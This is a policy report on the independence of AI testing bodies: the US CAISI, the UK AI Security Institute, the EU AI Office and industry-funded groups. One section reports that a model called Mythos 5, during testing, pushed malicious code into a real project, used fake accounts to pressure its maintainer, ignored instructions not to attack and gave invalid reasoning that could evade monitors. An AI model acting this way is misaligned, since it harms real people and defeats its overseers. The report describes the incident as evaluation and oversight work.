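Ties to Anthropic became a problem again in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the centre. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He held the post for four days. The White House had him removed after realising where he had worked, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

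A department official gave a blander account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It would have been legitimate to worry about putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. But the administration was also in conflict with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether the White House was guarding against a conflict of interest or punishing an opponent.

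Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, suggested in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, and asked why (Khanna, 2026). Published accounts, however, describe Fall's departure as a resignation.

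Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head and still held both posts in early November. This puts a Senate-confirmed official in charge, but a director with all of NIST to run has less time to defend one small office in an argument with the White House.

### The June order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the responsibility for testing the most advanced models to other agencies. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says the order tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. These officials also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA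 decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The order also called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work that the centre was already doing.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Her reply did not address the instruction to stop publishing.

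Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker choose a tool or copy a method. But that risk better justifies removing the details than withholding every conclusion. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted the need to protect sensitive systems but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports helped researchers and warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

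The White House has not published the voluntary framework, which it says it finalised on 1 August. On 3 August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked officials to explain how they assessed models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). On 1 September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies, including Cairncross's office and the Commerce Department, under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's legal authority for the arrangement.

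The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported around the start of November. The public therefore doesn't know which companies have joined, what they have promised or how much of the testing the centre does. Publishing the full list of participants seems unlikely to help a hacker, though secrecy about a company's vulnerabilities may protect the public.

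On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to ABC News, it said that Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

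The White House can properly influence what the testing office studies. The president is elected, and voters can judge a decision to study cyberattacks before bias. The office needs more independence when it decides what a test found. An informal reporting line makes it hard to tell whether the White House is directing the office's priorities or its findings, because there may be no public record of who gave an instruction or what it was.

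### Has anyone changed a finding?

None of the published reports describes an official, a company or a legislator changing a test result. The critics in the Associated Press story were worried about what could happen. The available evidence concerns which results the centre has published and how much they influenced the administration's decisions.

The centre released two substantial assessments after the June instruction, both of Chinese models, so the statement that it has stopped publishing needs qualifying. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. The second, produced jointly with the British institute, assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The centre published it on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest item in the news section of the centre's home page.

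These reports do not look like propaganda for American companies. The centre found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A lead of only six months was unwelcome news in Washington. The gap in cyberattack capability was even smaller, at about four months. GLM-5.2 was also potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models of its kind.

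NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a larger American lead. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks involving known flaws in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. The British institute's participation makes it less likely that the American government shaped these results. Carnegie Mellon University developed the second test and made it public, so outsiders can repeat at least part of the work.

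The centre's apparent omission of censorship results deserves more suspicion. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and censor answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited reports that the centre had stopped including such results in its latest assessments. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover its capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. An instruction from senior officials could explain this, but so could a staff shortage. Khanna asked Lutnick for an answer by 1 September.

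The centre's silence about American models is a bigger problem for the public. If it tests ten models and publishes only its reports on the two Chinese ones, those reports can be entirely accurate, but readers will learn nothing about the eight American models, which far more of them use. This selective publication could suit the companies, but the evidence suggests that White House officials are responsible for it. OpenAI wanted the centre to have more support, and no company is reported to have asked for the halt.

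In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, the public could read the company's description of a government finding but not the finding itself. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable because of their ability to help with cyberattacks, and lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. When a finding stays private, a company can choose to quote only the parts that favour it.

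The tests also seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer reported that the centre appeared to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall joined technical meetings with Anthropic. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. If this account is right, the people making the decision could disregard the centre's findings and had no need to change them.

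Transformer also reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed confidential, and its published work doesn't show which.

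## How independent are the UK institute and its counterparts?

Britain's AI Security Institute has several times the American centre's budget and publishes far more than the centre does about American companies' models. But its legal position is hardly stronger. Ministers can change its remit, leaders and funding without a new law, and it tests unreleased models only because companies let it. The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers over companies than similar bodies do, but it is part of a political institution.

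### A unit inside the Cabinet Office

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up in 2023. No statute created it, and it has no legal existence apart from its ministry. Until July 2026 its ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham scrapped on his first day as prime minister, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. Responsibility for the institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

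The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, but also to people whose job is to promote AI. The Cabinet Office now leads efforts to get civil servants to use AI, and a new taskforce at the centre of government looks for ways AI can help the economy grow. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports the promotion of Kanishka Narayan, who divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. A minister in this position has mixed interests if the institute finds a serious fault in a product the government is buying.

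Ministers have already used their freedom to redefine the institute's work. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He didn't need a vote in Parliament. Kyle had earlier promised to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day, but the government had not done so by late 2026.

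In an October 2026 speech, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the institute's task to that of the four factory inspectors Britain appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little. Unlike the institute, those inspectors had a legal right to enter mills without the owner's consent.

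Ministers also control the top appointments. The director changed twice in about two years. Adam Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, and then Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell took over, sharing the job. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in November. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI.

Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until she became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with supporting work on national security and economic growth. Holding both roles let her bring the institute's findings to the prime minister quickly, but it also meant she helped to run the tests of companies' models while advising the government on how the country could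 profit from AI.

The first chair, Ian Hogarth, had a more obvious conflict of interest. He is a technology investor who had put money into dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. When Sunak appointed him in 2023, the government said he had agreed to several measures to manage conflicts, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Selling them would remove the simplest worry, that a favourable test result could make the chair richer. But outsiders can't check whether he sold them unless the government also publishes what he sold and when. An investor may also have indirect interests, such as through a venture capital fund.

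The institute's core budget comes from taxpayers. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think tank briefing from about September 2024, puts the initial investment at more than £100 million and mentions a commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Published comparisons with the American centre imply a recent budget of roughly £60 million to £70 million a year. A commitment of several years makes hiring easier than it is for the American centre, which has to wait for Congress each year, but a later government can still cut the money.

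### Access by agreement

In May 2023 Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how vague the deal was. The companies had promised "early or priority access", and officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The companies refused because other governments would have asked for the same. Officials realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

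In return, the institute got some protection for its tests. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They can ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gives expert help with a harmless virus could probably do the same with a dangerous one.

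Companies have since given the institute more access. According to its blog, the institute can switch off their misuse filters when it tests a model's hacking skills, and by July 2026 it was also attacking the systems that companies use to monitor the AI agents they run internally.

It is less clear who decides what the institute publishes, because the detailed terms of access are not public. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute often disclosed neither its results nor whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He added that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

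The government wants more from these companies than access. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and it signed a similar one with OpenAI in July 2025. The institute has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, and it has published research with Anthropic on how attackers can corrupt a model's training data. These ties give ministers reasons to avoid a quarrel with the companies, though they don't oblige anyone to soften a test report. TIME pointed out that the government hopes the AI industry will help a weak economy, and that the companies can expand that industry or withdraw it.

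Many of the institute's senior researchers came from the companies it tests. Irving, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politicians have also gone from government to AI companies. Sunak, who negotiated the original access deal, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, more than a year after leaving office. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on either company's behalf.

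Companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the institute that pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million. OpenAI provided about £5.6 million of this, roughly a fifth. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, public bodies and charities.

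This money doesn't pay for the institute's tests, which would continue if OpenAI withdrew its contribution. But officials are in the awkward position of asking for donations from companies whose products they examine.

### Publishing the Mythos 5 findings

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on a simulated network, using seven AI models. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project instead of attacking the simulation's intended targets, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

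Anthropic first responded that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The response drew attention to the testers as well as the model.

To look for the causes in the model, the institute's researchers then replayed the task in a simulation without internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary the model used as its memory, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it often answered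 that the attack would harm real people.

The report contains another result that is unfavourable to Anthropic. Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid justifications more often than any other model tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project used AI coding tools. Järviniemi and colleagues also warned that such reasoning can hide misbehaviour from monitoring systems. Anthropic had already made this point about a separate incident in its own testing, where its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did.

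The institute published a detailed criticism of a named Anthropic product and compared it unfavourably with rivals, although it depends on Anthropic for access. It had published a critical finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, so it was not singling out Anthropic. Anthropic does not seem to have retaliated for the August report, since the October experiments included newer Claude models, and the researchers could read their full reasoning and switch off the filters against hacking.

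However, the institute could hardly have kept quiet about the original incident. The model had deceived real people, a member of the public had already examined the malicious code, and the institute needed help cleaning up from GitHub, which hosted the project. Anthropic also cooperated with the investigation. The two organisations discussed their findings and agreed on who could read the unredacted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

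They did disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One possible reason was better training, and another was that the newer models more often recognised when they were being tested. The institute's researchers thought the second reason might partly explain Claude Opus 5.5's good results. That explanation is less flattering to Anthropic, so the researchers' publication of it is modest evidence that the company did not control their conclusions.

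The institute also had a stake in the findings, because it was investigating an accident in its own test. It had left internet access open and had no monitoring to catch such behaviour as it happened. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route. Readers who blamed the model would pay less attention to these mistakes. The institute admitted them in August and has given its records to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. The Cabinet Office was less forthcoming. It did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

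The institute's independence would face a harder test if it made a serious finding about an unreleased model, and the company wanted that finding kept quiet and ministers found it inconvenient. No such case has become public. Perhaps none has happened, or perhaps the institute gave way in private.

### The EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

The European Commission's AI Office can do much more if a company refuses to cooperate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can act through the office to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

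The EU's AI Office is less protected from politics than national authorities are. The AI Act requires those authorities to use their powers independently and without bias, but has no similar rule to protect the office's staff from the commissioners above them. The office belongs to the Commission department that also promotes Europe's digital industry. The office must also protect trade secrets, which limits what it can publish about a model.

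Legal powers are of limited use without staff who know what to ask for. More than 100 days after its 2024 launch, the AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit, according to CFG, whereas the British institute had hired well-known researchers within its first three months. The office has grown since then, but its power to fine companies is too new to judge how well the office will use it.

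| Body | Legal basis | Main funding | Industry's role | Power to compel | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; part of the Cabinet Office | UK government | Grants access; helps fund research grants | None | Not guaranteed; terms of access not public |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision and AI Act | EU budget; €46.5 million to start | Subject to its rules; consulted on codes | Documents, evaluations, fines | Limited by duty to protect trade secrets |
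| Japan | None of its own; part of a government IT agency | Government | Joins working groups | None | Not guaranteed |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act; part of a state research institute | Government | Joins a research consortium | Held by the science ministry | Not guaranteed |
| Singapore | None of its own; a university research centre | S$50 million public grant in 2022 | Works through a foundation with company members | None | Academic research; not guaranteed for company tests |
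| Canada | None of its own; part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | Cooperates voluntarily | None | Not guaranteed |

South Korea comes closest to the European arrangement. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, so a minister can't abolish it by announcement alone. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which would not worry a large developer. The institute also works with a consortium that includes Naver, KT and Kakao, three of the country's largest technology companies. The companies contribute expertise and data, but the institute may also have to assess their models.

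Japan's institute belongs to an agency under the economy ministry, and its first director came from the insurer Sompo Japan. Under a 2025 law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government's AI policy, but the law sets no fines. Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. The centre works with the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to develop testing tools. The foundation's leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft.

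Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's. An institute that small can't run large tests of every important model, so it depends more on what companies and bigger institutes share with it.

These countries share some of the work through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss testing methods. Joint tests give a small institute access to results it could not produce alone, and make it harder for one government to suppress a finding. But *AI Safety Institutes* warns that differences in legal mandates can hinder data sharing. The AI Office, for example, may not be allowed to share information it has forced a company to provide.

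### Does access create dependence?

The researchers Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the first institutes in a 2024 report. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises their discussion of regulatory capture: the institutes need good relations with AI companies to test their models, and critics fear that close ties will undermine the institutes' impartiality. According to the report, a government also has more leverage than private testers over a company unwilling to comply.

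As with the American centre, this dependence could soften a report even if no company makes a threat. An official who wants early access to the next model may choose milder wording, and outsiders would find no trace of that choice. Companies can also choose which institute examines them, though some gave CFG a respectable reason for working with the British one, which was that it did the best work.

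The public evidence so far shows that companies have an opportunity to influence the institutes, but not that they have changed a result. This evidence would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture.

Supporters of cooperation reply that it gives the institutes knowledge they could not get otherwise, and the Mythos 5 investigation supports them. Anthropic normally has a smaller model summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reported that, in one of the incident's records, the summarising model seems to have stopped partway and refused to assist with plans for deceiving people. A tester with only the summaries would have missed part of the evidence, but the institute's researchers could read the full reasoning for their October report. Irving has also said that some experiments need so much access that only the companies can run them.

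This is a good argument for working closely with companies, but a weaker one for letting access depend on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. A law that guaranteed access would let the institute publish a harsh report without worrying about losing access to the next model. But the law might also make companies more guarded, with engineers handing over only what it required and no longer volunteering explanations.

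In 2024, when the new Labour government was promising binding rules, CFG thought they might weaken the institute's relations with companies, or might just stop companies from backing out of their voluntary commitments. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records and still talk to its staff every week, which suggests that legal powers and cooperation can coexist. But critics accuse bank supervisors of capture too, so guaranteed access would probably reduce the institute's dependence on companies without ending it.

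## Who runs the bodies that AI companies founded or fund?

The companies mostly run them. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints a director, and the Agentic AI Foundation guarantees board seats only to its eight highest-paying members. MLCommons, which writes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), elects a board made up mostly of technology company employees. The Partnership on AI has the most mixed board of the four, but it gets about half its income from companies.

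Their legal forms also differ. The Forum, MLCommons and the Linux Foundation, which houses the Agentic AI Foundation, are business leagues under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. A business league exists to advance the common interests of an industry, so it is proper for it to serve its members. The Partnership on AI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) and has to serve the public.

### One company, one director

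The Frontier Model Forum admits companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and are willing to contribute, according to its *Membership* page. Independent auditors and consumer groups can't meet the first condition. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Judging by their job titles, four of the six work in policy or external affairs.

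The Forum took in $2 million in membership dues in the year to June 2024, according to its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes non-profits' filings. The following year, its revenue was $3 million. Since it had four members for most of the first year and six in the second, each company probably pays about $500,000 a year.

On the same return, the Forum reported five voting directors, four of them independent. The fifth was its executive director, who draws a salary, so the independent four must have been the executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the tax form, "independent" mainly means that the organisation itself doesn't pay the director, regardless of who else does. MLCommons counted all nine of its directors as independent on the same basis.

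In its 2023 launch statement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum promised to give outsiders a role through an advisory board with diverse backgrounds, to be set up "over the coming months". An earlier version of its *Our mission* page still mentioned the plan, but the description of governance on the current page does not. The Forum also says on the current page that it does not lobby. This is consistent with its tax return, where it reported at most $2,000 of in-house lobbying, though its members lobby on their own account.

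The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founding companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and other risks. The companies' own association now decides which outside researchers get this money, including some who may study its members' models.

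### What a fee buys

The Agentic AI Foundation maintains shared software and protocols for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. It began in December 2025 with three donated projects. The best known is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. The other two came from OpenAI and the payments company Block.

| Member | Annual fee | What it gets |
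|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum: company | About $500,000 (estimate) | Appoints one director |
| Agentic AI Foundation: Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat |
| Agentic AI Foundation: Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing a shared board seat |
| Agentic AI Foundation: Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people to committees |
| Agentic AI Foundation: Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | No vote or seat |
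| MLCommons: company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | Voting rights |
| MLCommons: company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Voting rights |
| MLCommons: academic | Free | Voting rights |
| MLCommons: non-profit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | No vote |

The Agentic AI Foundation fees in the table are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. The MLCommons fees come from MLCommons' *Get Involved* and were due to rise in June 2025. Its paying members also owe a joining fee equal to one year's dues.

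Companies can buy seats at the Agentic AI Foundation, but joining early matters more than money. The eight Platinum members (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together pay $2.8 million a year. The foundation announced 18 new Gold members in February 2026 and four more in May. Those 22 companies together pay at least $4.4 million but have to share their representation. Huawei, one of the February group, can't buy a guaranteed seat while the Platinum places are full.

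Platinum members also control which projects the Agentic AI Foundation accepts. According to the foundation, its board appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each of the eight platinum members, and the committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The committee does not edit the protocols. Each project has its own rules for making changes, so an engineer from a small firm could influence MCP without her employer paying for a seat.

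MLCommons spreads its votes more widely. Small companies can vote while paying a fifth of what large ones pay, and professors can vote without paying anything. But a large charity or public agency pays as much as Google and can't vote. Elections also reserve seats for different groups. For the 2024 election, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024) lists an academic seat, two general seats and one for small organisations.

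Companies still dominate MLCommons. Seven of the nine directors on its *Leadership* page work for technology firms, including Google, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The working groups write the benchmarks, and 12 of the 19 chairs Kanter announced came from companies. Peter Mattson of Google chaired the AI safety group while serving as president of MLCommons.

Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm sell competing chips, so each would object to a speed benchmark that favoured another. Rivalry offers less protection against a safety test that is too easy for everyone, as with the cigarette tests. The first version of AILuminate, MLCommons' test of whether chatbots give harmful answers, graded systems largely against a reference built from existing models. A "good" grade meant that a chatbot did about as well as those models, which helps a buyer choose between products but not judge whether any of them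 is safe enough. The AILuminate working group is open to non-members, which counts in its favour.

### The Partnership on AI and Access Now

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies together with their critics. Its partners now include most of the large developers, as well as UNICEF, the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and South Korea's AI safety institute. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists 19 voting directors for 2024. They included Rohit Prasad of Amazon, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft (who is also a director of the Forum), Esha Bhandari of the ACLU and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University.

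The Partnership had revenue of $9.0 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave $750,000 over three years from 2022. The Partnership could probably survive the loss of any one company, but it would have to shrink drastically if they all left.

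Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also supported an outright ban on facial recognition technology that enables mass surveillance, a position several corporate members would have found hard to accept.

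Other campaign groups willing to criticise technology companies, such as the ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute, were still listed as partners in the 2025 annual report. Membership may give them useful access, or it may require so little of them that they see no reason to leave.

The Partnership does publish criticism. In 2019 it warned American courts against relying on risk-scoring software to decide who should stay in jail before trial, though its main corporate funders were not the leading sellers of that software. Its recent work is closer to its funders' business. In one report it examined how model providers document the effects of their models, and in another it found that companies' efforts at transparency largely leave out workers. This work criticizes industry-wide practices, which a funder can tolerate more easily than a finding about its own product. The Forum has gone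 less far. None of the 13 briefs and reports in its annual report has a title that suggests an assessment of a named member.

### When a funder sees the test first

The clearest dispute over a funder's access concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role.

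Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. A developer that keeps such a promise can still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which raises the score without training on the answers.

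In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had announced. The difference is not evidence of cheating, because the released model was not the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the problem set had changed. But Epoch AI published a result that made its funder's announcement look less impressive, which is better evidence of independence than a statement of principle.

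A company can also get privileged access without funding the benchmark. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and could publish only the best result. Suppose that 27 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest will be about 20 points too high on average. The Arena's operators replied that any developer could test privately. (Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta.)

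The same questions about access apply to the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation back. It addresses the public, so parents may treat its conclusions as advice on which products to trust. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it controls OpenAI and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it has a financial interest in ChatGPT's success. With two rival backers, the institute is less likely to favour one company's chatbot over the other's, but it would still need to choose which products to assess, and how, without asking its donors.

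### How private documents reach public rules

The Partnership on AI says that NIST cited the Partnership's report on documentation. It also lists its contribution to the EU's code of practice among its achievements for 2025. These are the Partnership's own accounts of its influence, and a citation doesn't show that the report changed what NIST wrote.

Laws can also adopt a format that companies invented. Before any law required them, several developers had published "frontier safety frameworks", which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards. The Forum then published briefs and technical reports on what such a framework should contain. California's SB 53 and the EU code now both require one. Legislators decided to make the frameworks mandatory, but they took the basic design from the companies that must comply.

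The Linux Foundation has a more formal route through an affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation, which may submit finished specifications to the joint technical committee of ISO and the IEC. National bodies then vote on them under an accelerated procedure. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021. The Agentic AI Foundation could presumably use the same route for MCP.

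OpenAI and Google adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP) within months of its release, and by December 2025 the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) called it "the universal standard protocol" for connecting models to tools. A public agency that builds an AI agent now has little reason to pick anything else, because the tools it wants already support MCP. The agency also inherits the security decisions made for MCP. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it, and a revision in March 2025 added one. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) listed government organisations among the new members, but those that join free as Associates get no vote.

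### Speed, expertise and cost

Defenders of these bodies say they work faster than governments or formal committees, know more about the technology and cost the public nothing. The claim about speed is correct. The Forum began hiring staff in October 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had published nine issue briefs and four technical reports. EN 18286 alone took CEN and CENELEC more than three years. But the Forum can move quickly because only six companies have to agree, and its documents impose no duties on anyone.

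The claim about expertise is strongest where the knowledge is secret. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could hardly have done this, since a company won't publicly describe a new way around its safeguards. The Forum has also produced a common scale for rating how serious a breach of a model's safeguards against cyberattacks is. The companies know these failures best, but they also have an interest in a scale that makes most failures look minor, so it would be worth having an outside group rate the same cases.

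Expertise can also come from outside the companies, however. One of the AI Safety Fund's most useful products is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the test, and the companies contributed money, which a public fund could also have provided.

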